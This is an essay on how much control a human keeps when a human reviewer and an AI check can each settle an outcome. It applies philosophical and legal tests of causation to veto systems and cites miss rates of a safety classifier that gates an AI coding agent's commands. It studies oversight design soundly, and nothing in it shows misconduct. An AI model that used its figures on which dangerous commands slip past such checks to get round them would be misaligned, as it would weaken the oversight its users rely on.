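# Human control when a human and an AI are each enough to produce the outcome

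## When a human and an AI can each settle the outcome

Human control of an AI system usually means that a person can approve, stop or change what the system does. Often that person is not the only check. A company that runs a chatbot may send each request to both an automatic filter and a human reviewer, and a refusal from either is final. A car may brake because the driver presses the pedal or because its sensors detect an obstacle. Engineers build in two checks because one may catch what the other misses, but this makes it hard to say how much control the human has. When the filter and the reviewer both refuse a request, it would still have been refused if either one had approved it.

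Philosophers and lawyers already know this problem from cases such as two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment. They call it overdetermination when two or more parties actually make choices that are each enough for the outcome, and none acts ahead of the others. In preemption, by contrast, one choice produces the outcome and so prevents a backup from producing it. The simplest idea of control is that the outcome would have been different without the human's choice. This condition fails in overdetermination, because the AI's choice would still have been enough.

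### One system, two equations

A little notation makes the trouble exact. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a situation by a set of variables and a set of structural equations, which are rules that give the value of one variable from the values of others. Take an action that a human and an AI both review. Let H be 1 if the human vetoes it and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the AI vetoes it and 0 if not, where a veto is a choice that is enough on its own to stop the action. The outcome variable Y is 1 if the action is blocked. The structural equation is then

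Y = H or A.

The equation runs only from right to left, so changing H can change Y, but forcing Y to some value would not change H. To find out what would have happened if the human had chosen differently, one replaces the human's actual choice with the other value, leaves everything else alone and recalculates Y.

An outcome has but-for dependence on a choice if it would not have happened if only that choice had been different. Suppose the human vetoes and the AI does not. Setting H to 0 changes Y from 1 to 0, so the human's veto is a but-for cause of the block. Now suppose both veto. Setting either H or A to 0 leaves the other at 1, so Y stays at 1. Neither veto is a but-for cause, although the action would have gone ahead if neither had vetoed.

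The system also has a description in terms of approvals. Let H now stand for the human's approval, A for the AI's approval and Y for the action going ahead. The equation becomes

Y = H and A.

A system in which either party can veto an action is the same as one in which both must approve it, because an action that nobody vetoes is one that both have approved. Halpern illustrates the two equations with two forest fires, one in which either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to burn the forest down and one in which the fire needed both. A single system of vetoes and approvals contains both patterns. Either party's veto is enough to block an action, but both approvals are needed for it to go ahead, so which pattern applies depends on the outcome.

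When both parties must approve an action, blocking it can be overdetermined, but going ahead cannot. If the action went ahead, both parties approved it, and a veto from either would have stopped it, so each approval is a but-for cause. If the action was blocked, one or both parties vetoed it, and if both did, neither veto is a but-for cause.

The but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Even so, when two culpable people each do something that would have caused the damage alone, courts hold both liable. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical overdetermination. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory made counterfactual accounts of causation popular, set them aside because he thought they elicit no clear judgements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia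 of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Others, including Halpern, have tried to repair the test.

### The filter example

How much the failure matters depends on how often both checks would stop the same request. Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive, of which an AI filter would stop 90 and a human reviewer would stop 80. They give their verdicts at the same time and judge independently, meaning that the reviewer is equally likely to stop a request whether or not the filter would. Multiplying the rates therefore gives the number of requests that both, only one, or neither would stop.

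| | Human would stop it | Human would let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would stop it | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| AI would let it through | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The human and the AI together stop 98 requests. On the but-for test, the AI gets credit for 18 of these, the human for 8, and nobody for the other 72. Removing them from the system gives the same figures. Without the human, the system would stop 90 requests, a loss of 8, and without the AI it would stop 80, a loss of 18. With both removed it would stop none, a loss of 98, which includes the 72 requests that are still stopped when only one of them is removed.

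Real checks may not be independent. If a filter stops 90 of 100 harmful requests and a reviewer stops 80, the number that both stop could be anywhere from 70 to 80. If it is 80, the reviewer catches only requests the filter also catches, so the human's but-for credit falls to zero and 10 harmful requests get through, instead of the 2 expected under independence.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real counterpart. Claude Code is a tool in which an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission for each command; in auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the commands instead. Anthropic compared human review with the classifier using 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts. Of these 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers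 blocked 143 and the classifier blocked 937. Both caught 137, only the classifier caught 800, only the testers caught 6, and neither caught 110.

The study compared the two checks but did not combine them. If Anthropic had given each a veto, together they would have stopped 943 commands. Only the classifier would have stopped 800 of these and only the humans would have stopped 6, so each gets but-for credit for those. Both would have stopped the other 137, so neither gets but-for credit for them. If the humans and the classifier had judged independently, the humans would have caught about 16 commands that the classifier missed, rather than 6, so their catches overlapped somewhat more than chance predicts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and developers on real projects might be more careful.

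A check can earn more but-for credit simply because the check beside it got worse. Comparing these numbers with the invented example shows this practical weakness. The classifier's hit rate, 89%, is almost the same as the filter's 90%, yet the filter gets credit for 18% of all the harmful requests and the classifier for 76% of all the dangerous commands. The difference comes from the humans, who caught 80% of the harmful requests but under 14% of the dangerous commands.

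### The arrangements in use

Simultaneous vetoes are only one way to combine humans and AI. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies these combinations by the human's causal position. A human is "in the loop", like a gate, if the process can produce no effective output without that person's contribution. A human is "on the loop", like a switch, if the process produces its output by default but the human can prevent, modify or override it. In an older, influential scale of automation levels, these two positions are just consecutive steps. At level 5, which Baum and Laux would call a gate, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, which they would call a switch, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

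The simplest gate is required approval, where an action cannot go ahead until a human signs off. For example, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the European Union's AI Act, bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The article also requires override power over high-risk systems in general, meaning the ability to stop or change an action that goes ahead by default. The people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the provision takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, which includes biometric identification, and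 on 2 August 2028 for the other.

The same equation can describe both required approval and override power, since in both the action goes ahead only if the AI proposes it and the human does not refuse. But if the human doesn't respond because they are asleep, busy or absent, the action is blocked under required approval and goes ahead under override power.

In backup automation, the machine acts if the human fails to. A car with automatic emergency braking stops if either the driver or the system brakes. Baum and Laux point out that the system brakes too fast for a person to correct it in the moment, although someone could adjust its sensitivity beforehand. So the driver can stop the car but cannot cancel a stop that the system has begun. The human can also be the backup. When the classifier in Claude Code has blocked three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to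 asking the user.

Approval by either party turns the veto system inside out, since one yes is enough. Auto mode comes close to this. If the classifier passes a command, it runs without any word from the user, and if the classifier blocks it, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user for the go-ahead. (There are exceptions. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination belongs to a category that the classifier should never approve, and a user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.)

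| Arrangement | The action goes ahead if | If the human does nothing | What can be overdetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required approval | the AI and the human both approve | it stays blocked | blocking |
| Override power | the AI approves and the human does not stop it | the AI's decision stands | blocking |
| Backup automation | neither the human nor the AI stops it | the AI can still stop it | blocking, if both act at once |
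| Approval by either party | the human or the AI approves | the AI's decision stands | going ahead |

The choice of arrangement changes both the outcomes and who gets credit for them. Suppose the same filter and reviewer handle the 100 harmful requests, but either can approve a request alone. The system then stops only the 72 requests that both refuse. Each of those blocks has two but-for causes, because a yes from either party would have let the request through. Of the 28 that go ahead, 18 have only the human's approval, 8 have only the AI's, and 2 have both. Only the outcomes of those 2 requests are overdetermined, whereas in the earlier arrangement it was the 72 blocks.

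Baum and Laux's categories describe a person's role in a whole process, which can differ from their role in a single outcome. Baum and Laux note that someone "on the loop" who steps in and changes the direction of a decision becomes necessary for that result. In the 72 doubly refused requests of the original example, the reviewer steps in but changes nothing, because the filter has also refused. They also hold that a person who watches and deliberately does not intervene makes no causal difference to the output. That is true if the alternative is having no person there, but not if it is the veto this person could have cast, so a but-for claim about inaction needs to specify the alternative.

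*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) counts a question to the human as real only if the answer can change which outputs the machine may go on to produce. Halting the machine with no output does not count. A route planner that offers the driver one route to accept or reject is therefore "trivial monitoring", while one that offers several routes gives the driver a real query. A compulsory yes-or-no sign-off is thus necessary for Baum and Laux but trivial for Chiodo and colleagues, although they call the power to halt a crucial safety role. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a sign-off lets the human decide whether anything happens but not what happens. Baum and Laux's distinction is more useful for determining who blocked an action.

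Both classifications help with the common complaint that the human is only a "rubber stamp", which covers two different problems. In the first, the human's approval is not needed because the action would go ahead whatever the human answered, as when the AI's approval is already enough. In the second, a refusal would stop the action, but the human always approves. Baum and Laux describe this second case, in which someone must click "approve" on every decision but does so without real judgement, and so provides no oversight. Fixing the first problem requires changing how the system is set up, which would not help with a reviewer who approves everything.

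### Three questions about control

Much of the confusion about human control comes from treating three questions as one: who caused the outcome, who could have changed it, and whose judgment the system follows. The but-for test is meant to answer the first, and it covers only what would have happened if one choice in the actual case had been different.

Some AI researchers take a strict view of who could have changed an outcome. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), a person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had a strategy to prevent it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) specifies that the strategy must work no matter how the others act. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives the example of two factories that can dump a pollutant and kill a fish. If each factory holds 10 kg, either can save the fish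 by not dumping its share. If each holds 20 kg, either factory's share is enough to kill the fish, so neither can guarantee its survival and neither is responsible for its death. This holds even when only one factory dumps, although under the but-for test that factory would be the culprit.

In the filter example, the strict reading makes nobody responsible for any of the 98 blocked requests, since neither party could have ensured that a request went through. It makes both responsible for the 2 that got through. But the human reviewer could have blocked any of the 100 requests, including the 20 that a human would have let through. Knowing that a human could have stopped a given request therefore doesn't tell us whether the human would have noticed that it was harmful.

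Whose judgment the system follows is a further question, beyond who causes the outcome and who has the power to settle it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, and that a substantial causal contribution may not be enough either, for instance if the person cannot appreciate what the system can do. They require, among other things, that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, say that a system tracks a reason only if a change in that reason would change what the system does. A self-driving car may slow, merge and yield correctly and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly, if it would drive the same way for a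 driver in a hurry.

When the reviewer and the filter can each veto a request, the reviewer can make the system stricter but not more lenient. Any new refusal by the reviewer takes effect, but if the reviewer decides that some kind of request is harmless, the filter still blocks it. But the company may have built the filter to apply a policy that people wrote. In that case, the 18 refusals made by the filter alone may also reflect human judgment, even though the reviewer on duty would have allowed those requests.

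## Is each veto a cause when both are cast at once?

In the filter example, the AI filter and the human reviewer both veto 72 of the 100 harmful requests. Suppose the two vetoes on each of these requests arrive at the same moment. If either had been missing, the other would still have blocked the request.

One view is that neither veto caused the block. This view assumes that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, and that each veto must be tested separately. Someone who accepts the first assumption but tests the vetoes together will conclude that the pair caused the block, because the request would have gone through if both parties had approved it. Someone who rejects the first assumption can say that each veto was a cause, even though the other would have been enough.

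In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) uses "individualism" for the view that each is a cause and "collectivism" for the view that only the pair is. He spends little time on the view that neither is a cause. When two rocks hit a window at once, the throws clearly have something to do with the damage, since the window did not break by itself. The choice between individualism and collectivism changes the reviewer's record. Under individualism, the reviewer caused 80 blocks and the filter caused 90. Under collectivism, the reviewer caused 8 alone, the filter caused 18 alone, and they caused 72 together.

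### Why Lewis left such cases out

David Lewis defined a cause as the first in a chain of actual events, each of which would not have happened without the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this definition helps when a backup could have acted but didn't, because the outcome then depends on some step along the way, such as a bullet already in the air. It does not help with simultaneous vetoes. Suppose each veto sends a stop signal to the server. The reviewer's signal depends on the reviewer's veto, but the block does not depend on the reviewer's signal, because the filter's signal has also arrived.

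If each veto were obviously a cause, Lewis's theory would be refuted, but Lewis refused to test it on cases where judgements are unclear. That rule is reasonable for philosophers, but a company that wants to know what its reviewers contribute still needs an answer for the 72 requests. Lewis's own theories don't settle the question because, according to Schaffer, he favoured treating the pair of vetoes as the cause on theoretical grounds in 1986, while his 2000 account makes each veto a cause.

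Other philosophers have doubted that the problem is real. Jaegwon Kim thought that two sufficient causes could coincide only through conspiracy or extraordinary luck. Schaffer replies that engineers arrange such cases on purpose, as when ten columns support a roof that five could hold up. The filter example is similar because the company sends every request to both checks, so it is no surprise that both often refuse.

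Martin Bunzl argued instead that each rock is necessary, because the window would have broken slightly differently without it. Similarly, one could say that a request with two refusals in its log is a different event from a request with one. Schaffer objects that this makes almost anything a cause, since even a dog barking in the distance during a murder makes some tiny physical difference to how the victim dies.

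### Schaffer's case for crediting each one

Schaffer begins with the fact that people use causes to predict outcomes, explain them, bring them about and hold someone responsible. Someone who learns only that the reviewer vetoed a request can predict that it will not go ahead, and can explain afterwards why it did not. As for responsibility, Schaffer doubts that a judge would excuse a rock-throwing vandal because another rock was on its way. He quotes the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, who says that unless people act in concert, the law must establish the responsibility of each one independently. Calling the people a joint cause does not establish what each of them is responsible for.

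The argument about bringing about outcomes is weaker for vetoes. When two rocks hit a window at once, throwing either one harder breaks the window more violently, so each throw still influences how the window breaks. A veto is either cast or not, so in Y = H or A, the reviewer's choice makes no difference to Y once A is 1.

Schaffer also argues that an unbroken process leads from each throw to the broken window, and that this is nearly enough to make the throw a cause. He adds that the event must be essential to the process. Otherwise, painting the rock purple before it was thrown would count as a cause of the broken window. Vetoes pass this test easily if each sends its own signal to the server.

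Schaffer then presents collectivists with a dilemma. If neither throw does anything to the window by itself, it is hard to see how the two together can break it. If each causes part of the damage, it is hard to deny that each is a cause, since its contribution alone would have broken the window. This argument is persuasive for rocks, because their forces add up. Schaffer restricts it to such cases and allows that magic spells and omissions may work differently. A veto is more like a spell, since it stops a request only because a rule makes every refusal final.

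Schaffer's last argument starts from how wording affects people's judgments about causes. People who hear about nine riflemen tend to think that each killed the prisoner, but people who hear about one firing squad tend to credit the squad. Schaffer can explain the judgment about the squad, because speakers often pick out one cause and ignore the rest, such as the gunpowder. He thinks collectivists have no comparable explanation for the judgment about the riflemen. Readers of an incident report could likewise judge differently depending on whether it credits "the safety system" or "the reviewer and the filter".

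Schaffer reports several collectivist replies. Louis Loeb found it unclear whether either of two assassins who fire at once has killed the victim, but an unclear judgement is not evidence that the two killed him only together. D. H. Mellor argued that a cause must make its outcome more probable, which neither event does when the other already guarantees the outcome. Schaffer answers that a cause can lower the probability of its outcome, as when a weak thrower breaks a window that a stronger thrower would otherwise have tried to break.

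The best reply is that an outcome usually depends on its causes, and that this dependence is as good a guide to causation as an unbroken process. Schaffer responds that dependence is already known to fail when one cause preempts another, so it is the less reliable guide where causes are redundant. He adds that this failure had undermined the theories collectivists relied on. That was a strong point in 2003, but Halpern has since produced a definition of causation that handles the standard cases of preemption and still makes the pair the cause when neither veto comes first. Collectivists therefore no longer have to rely on a theory that fails in other cases.

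### The NESS test

Courts have to decide these cases, because someone has to bear the loss. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have burned it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the railway liable, although its fire made no difference under a strict but-for test.

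The best-developed legal test for such cases is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the test to H. L. A. Hart and Honoré and credits Richard Wright with working it out in much greater detail.

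The set containing only the reviewer's veto, H = 1, is sufficient for the block, because Y is 1 whether A is 0 or 1. Removing H = 1 leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, because Y would be 0 if H and A were both 0. The reviewer's veto is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning shows that the filter's veto is too. Neither veto is necessary in the larger set of H = 1 and A = 1, but the test requires only one set in which the factor is necessary.

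Wright contrasts the strong necessity of the but-for test with weak necessity, which requires only that a cause be necessary to one sufficient set of actual conditions, even if another such set exists. A stricter rule, which Schaffer attributes to J. L. Mackie, requires a cause to belong to every minimal sufficient set that actually occurs. The filter's veto and the reviewer's veto are each such a set, and neither contains the other, so neither veto is a cause under this rule. Individualists and collectivists can therefore agree about which sets are sufficient and still disagree about whether a second sufficient set prevents the members of the first from being causes.

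Halpern's main objection to the NESS test is that it does not define "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons a cup of tea, and Pamela drinks it and dies. A set of conditions sufficient for her death would include the poisoning and the drinking. If some people are immune to the poison, the set must also include the fact that Pamela is not, and if there is an antidote, it must include the fact that nobody gave it to her. Halpern sees no obvious point at which to stop adding conditions.

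Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses structural equations to limit the list of conditions needed for sufficiency. A set is sufficient if the outcome follows whatever values the other variables in the model take. A veto is sufficient in Y = H or A because that equation is written on the assumption that the server enforces vetoes. If the server sometimes ignores them, the model needs a variable for enforcement, and the reviewer's veto is sufficient only together with enforcement. The veto is still a necessary element of that larger set, so it remains a cause.

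Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed an earlier formal version of the test and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation. Beckers objects that it can miss even a but-for cause, such as the shot of a supervisor who steps in when a trainee assassin fails to fire. He also criticises a 2004 version by Baldwin and Neufeld because its results depend on how a rule is written. If two required approvals are both missing, neither absence is a cause when the equation uses "and", but both are when the same rule is rewritten with "or". That would be a serious fault here, since engineers can describe the same system in terms of vetoes or approvals. Under Beckers's version, both absences are causes in either notation.

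### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, kept the but-for test but allowed it to be run in a situation that differs from the actual one. They published their definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it in 2015. All three versions have the same three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both actually happened.
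2. In some permitted situation, changing the proposed cause changes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause also meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ over which situations the second condition permits. The original allows other variables to be switched to values they did not actually have. The outcome must then disappear when the proposed cause changes. It must also occur when the proposed cause keeps its actual value, even if any of the unswitched variables are held at their actual values. The 2005 version adds that the outcome must still occur if only some of the switches are made.

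To test the reviewer's veto on these two versions, switch the filter's veto off:

- H = 0 and A = 0 gives Y = 0, so the outcome disappears.
- H = 1 and A = 0 gives Y = 1, so the veto is enough by itself.
- H = 1 and A = 1 gives Y = 1, so the outcome also occurs without the switch, as the 2005 version requires.

The reviewer's veto is a cause, and by the same calculation so is the filter's.

In the modified version, one may hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. The filter's veto must therefore stay on when the reviewer's is tested alone:

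- H = 0 and A = 1 gives Y = 1, so the reviewer's veto fails.
- H = 1 and A = 0 gives Y = 1, so the filter's veto fails.
- H = 0 and A = 0 gives Y = 0, so the two together pass.

Since neither veto passes alone, the pair contains nothing superfluous. The pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each veto part of a cause.

The versions of the definition disagree less than they seem to. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense, and he proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two earlier ones. But the modified definition distinguishes a reviewer who vetoes alone, who is a cause, from one who vetoes alongside the filter, who is only part of a cause. The earlier definitions count both reviewers as causes.

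Withheld approvals work the same way. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, consider a plan that needs two tasks when nobody performs either. On the modified definition, the two omissions together cause the plan to fail. The same applies to plans that need more tasks if nobody does any of them, so if ten reviewers all refuse approval, the cause consists of all ten refusals together.

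The verdict can also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add three variables, "only the human vetoed", "only the AI vetoed" and "both vetoed", and the request is blocked if any of them is 1. When both veto, the first two are 0, and the modified definition allows us to hold them there. If we then remove the human's veto, "both vetoed" becomes 0 and the request is no longer blocked. The same is true of the AI's veto, so each veto is a cause by itself. Suppose instead we add just one variable, "only the AI vetoed", and the request is blocked if that variable is 1 or the human vetoes. The human's veto is then a cause, and the AI's is not even part of one.

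Halpern, who gives both models for a forest fire, considers this dependence on the choice of variables a strength, because people who care how an outcome came about should put that into the model. It is also a danger when dividing credit between a human and an AI. The same requests are blocked in all these models, so a company that wants to report that its reviewers are in control could get that answer by choosing its variables.

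Some extra variables do not have this effect. Halpern also considers a machine that counts two votes and passes a measure if at least one is in favour. Both votes remain parts of the cause. On an alternative definition that the philosopher Ned Hall considered, neither vote is a cause, because removing one changes the count through which the other takes effect.

### Beckers's counterfactual condition

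So far the NESS test has treated each veto as acting directly on the outcome. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, shows what goes wrong when there are steps in between. His example has two assassins, but the same equations fit a review system in which the reviewer's veto closes a request at once and the filter's veto closes it only if the reviewer's has not. Let R be 1 if the reviewer's veto closes the request and F be 1 if the filter's does:

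R = H

F = A and not R

Y = R or F

Suppose the reviewer vetoes (H = 1). Under the direct test, H = 1 is not a cause of the block (Y = 1), because a set is sufficient only if it fixes the last step. Any sufficient set must therefore include R = 1, which is enough without H = 1. Wright solved this by allowing chains of direct causes, so H = 1 causes the block by causing R = 1, which causes Y = 1.

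But tracing causation through chains counts too many things as causes. Suppose instead that the reviewer approves the request and the filter vetoes it. The approval, H = 0, causes R = 0. Together, R = 0 and the filter's veto are sufficient for F = 1, but the veto alone is not, so R = 0 is a cause of F = 1. F = 1 in turn causes the block. The chain therefore makes the reviewer's approval a cause of the block, which is absurd.

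Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS) adds a condition. A chain of direct NESS causes must lead from the factor to the outcome along some path, and the factor must have another possible value that would not have led to the same outcome along that path or any part of it. The approval's path runs through R and F. The only alternative to approval is a veto, which would also have led to a block, through R alone. R is part of the approval's path, so the approval is not a cause.

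When both parties veto at once and each acts directly, the reviewer's veto (H = 1) leads straight to the block (Y = 1). If the reviewer had approved, the filter's veto would still have been enough to block the request, and the approval would have contributed nothing. The reviewer's veto therefore counts as a cause under CNESS, as does the filter's. CNESS's counterfactual condition is weaker than but-for dependence because it requires only that a different choice would have played a different role, not that it would have changed the outcome.

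### Finding overdetermination in a log

Engineers often have a record of events rather than a set of equations. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) define overdetermination for this setting in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*. A labelled transition system maps the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. On their definition, two events overdetermine an outcome if the outcome occurs when both are present and when either one alone is removed, but not when both are removed.

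Checking one pair of events takes four runs of the system, and the work grows in proportion to the number of time steps. In the filter example, the only requests that pass this check are the 72 that both the human and the filter refuse. The 18 that only the filter refuses fail the check because they go ahead when its veto is removed.

This definition also covers preemption, so Sarmiento and colleagues separate the cases by tracing the path from each event to the outcome. When two vetoes arrive together, both paths are complete and end at the same time. If both vetoes make the same fact true, such as "request refused", the case is "symmetric". If each veto makes a different fact true and either fact is enough for the outcome, the case is "synchronous duplicative". They prove that both events are causes in either case under their NESS-based definition.

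Sarmiento and colleagues also require that an event can be removed without another having to take its place. If a reviewer must click either "approve" or "refuse", removing the refusal means adding an approval, and they leave such forced choices to more expressive models. Ignoring the requirement could produce a wrong answer under required approval, where a request without a decision stays blocked. Deleting the reviewer's refusal would then seem to make no difference, even if the filter had approved the request and only the reviewer had stopped it.

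### Do idle factors get credit too?

A definition of cause loose enough to count both vetoes might also count actions that contributed nothing to the outcome. Halpern discusses a prisoner who dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. Loading B's gun clearly did not cause the death.

Suppose a review system has a filter that can only flag a request, and the flag blocks the request only if a supervisor confirms it, while a reviewer can block the request alone. The filter flags a request, the supervisor does not confirm the flag, and the reviewer blocks the request. On the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the ignored flag is a cause of the block, because the definition allows us to suppose that the supervisor confirms and the reviewer does not veto, and then whether the request is blocked depends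 on the flag. The 2005 version was designed to prevent this result. On that version the flag is not a cause, because if we remove only the reviewer's veto, the request goes ahead despite the flag. The flag is also not a cause on the modified version or the NESS test.

Beckers changes the prisoner's case so that C shoots only if B does not. In the review system, the reviewer would then block the request exactly when the supervisor does not confirm the flag. The flag is still idle. But if there had been no flag and the supervisor had nevertheless confirmed, the reviewer would not have blocked the request. Neither change alone would have been enough to let it through, so on the modified definition the ignored flag is part of a cause. CNESS and plain NESS exclude it, because the only set in which the flag is necessary includes a confirmation that never happened. Beckers takes this as a reason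 to prefer CNESS.

The two earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions give stranger results. Under them, if candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if a candidate C also runs and gets no votes. If eight of A's voters had switched to C, one more vote for C would have produced a tie, so each of B's voters would have helped A by not voting for C. The modified definition avoids this result because it does not allow such switches.

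Graded judgements raise a similar problem. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the earlier definitions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms. Now suppose a system adds risk scores from a filter and a reviewer and blocks a request at 80. If the filter gives 100 and the reviewer gives 60, then under the earlier definitions, whether the reviewer is a cause of the block would depend on whether the filter could have given a score like 50 instead.

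An unneeded precaution is the hardest idle factor to exclude. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison, so the equation is again Y = H or A, and both conditions are true. Applying each definition to these cases gives the following results.

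| Definition | Reviewer's veto when both veto | Ignored flag | Ignored flag with the reviewer as fallback | Unneeded antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS | cause | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| Original Halpern–Pearl | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Updated Halpern–Pearl | cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | part of a cause | not a cause | part of a cause | part of a cause |
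| CNESS | cause | not a cause | not a cause | cause |

The columns for the veto and the antidote must be identical because these definitions use only the equations and the actual values, which are the same in both cases. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's remedy is to consider what is normal as well. A situation counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. A world with poison and no antidote is less normal, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

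This may be too strict for safeguards. The filter and the reviewer both miss only 2 of the 100 harmful requests. If "normal" means usual, a world where both approve is less normal than one where both refuse, so the pair of vetoes also loses its credit as a cause. The same happens if "normal" means what the two checks are supposed to do, since they are supposed to refuse.

A more promising difference is that there was a harmful request to block but no poison to neutralize. If a user withdraws a request just as the reviewer refuses it, the refusal has the same structure as the antidote, and under the NESS test it is a cause of the request not going ahead. A company that counts the blocks its reviewers cause should therefore leave out requests that were no longer pending when the veto arrived.

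## When one safeguard acts before the other

Two vetoes rarely take effect at the same moment. A filter can act in a fraction of a second, while a reviewer may need a minute, so one usually determines the outcome before the other acts, which is called preemption. The but-for test fails here too, because the backup would have produced the same outcome, but most people can easily say which veto was the cause. Lewis (2000) therefore insists in *Causation As Influence* that a theory of causation must handle preemption correctly.

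### Early preemption

In early preemption, something stops the backup before the outcome occurs. Suppose a car's automatic braking system detects a stalled lorry and brakes. The driver has also seen the lorry and is about to brake, but feels the car slowing and doesn't. The car stops in time, as it would have if the driver had braked instead.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, models a case of this kind with two poisoners. For the car, let A be 1 if the system brakes, B be 1 if the driver brakes and S be 1 if the car stops in time:

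A = 1

B = not A

S = A or B

Setting A to 0 turns B to 1, so S stays at 1 and the automatic braking is not a but-for cause. But the driver did not brake, so B was actually 0. If we hold B at 0 and set A to 0, S becomes 0, so the automatic braking is a cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also lets us hold B at 0, so it too counts the automatic braking as a cause. This reasoning works only because the model has a variable for the driver. Without B, the car in the model would stop whatever the system did, and the automatic braking would appear to make no difference.

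Holding facts fixed can also lead us to credit a safeguard that deserves no credit. In another of Hitchcock's cases, an assistant bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and a friend then poisons the coffee to make the assistant look like a hero. The friend would not have added the poison if the antidote had not been there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote counts as saving the drinker's life, but many people deny that it did. Something similar could happen when engineers test a filter. If they inject dangerous commands only while the filter is on, each blocked command looks like a disaster the filter prevented, even though there would have been no dangerous command with the filter off.

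Hitchcock solves this by distinguishing a variable's default value, which we expect if nothing intervenes, from its deviant values. He trusts the but-for test as long as a variable on the paths from the candidate cause to the outcome departs from its default only if an earlier one on those paths has. The filter test meets this condition, because with the filter off there is no attack and no harm. The but-for verdict that the filter prevented nothing therefore stands. The car case does not meet the condition, because the driver brakes exactly when the system fails to, so Hitchcock instead holds the driver's inaction fixed.

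### Late preemption

Sometimes nothing interrupts the backup until the outcome has occurred. In Lewis's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it used to be. Similarly, an AI monitor and a human operator might both send a stop command to a running program. The AI's command arrives first and ends the program, so the operator's command, which arrives a second later, has no effect.

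A model that contains only the two commands and the outcome has the equation Y = H or A, with H and A both 1. That is the same model as for simultaneous vetoes, so it cannot separate the cause from the backup. The remedy is to add a variable for what each command did. Let F be 1 if the AI's command ends the program and R be 1 if the operator's command does:

F = A

R = H and not F

Y = F or R

In the actual case F is 1 and R is 0. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition then gives these results:

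- If we set A to 0 and hold R at 0, then Y = 0, so the AI's command is a cause.
- If we set H to 0, then F is still 1 and Y = 1, so the operator's command is not a cause.
- If we set both to 0, then Y = 0, but the AI's command already passes alone, so the operator's command is superfluous and is not even part of a cause.

To hold R at 0, we have to imagine an odd case in which the AI sends no command, the operator's command reaches a program that is still running, and the program keeps running anyway. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, notices the same oddity in the case of the rocks, where Billy's accurate throw would have to miss an intact bottle by some miracle. Hitchcock also doubts that people think about such intermediate steps when they judge who killed whom. That doubt matters less for computers, because engineers can look up the steps.

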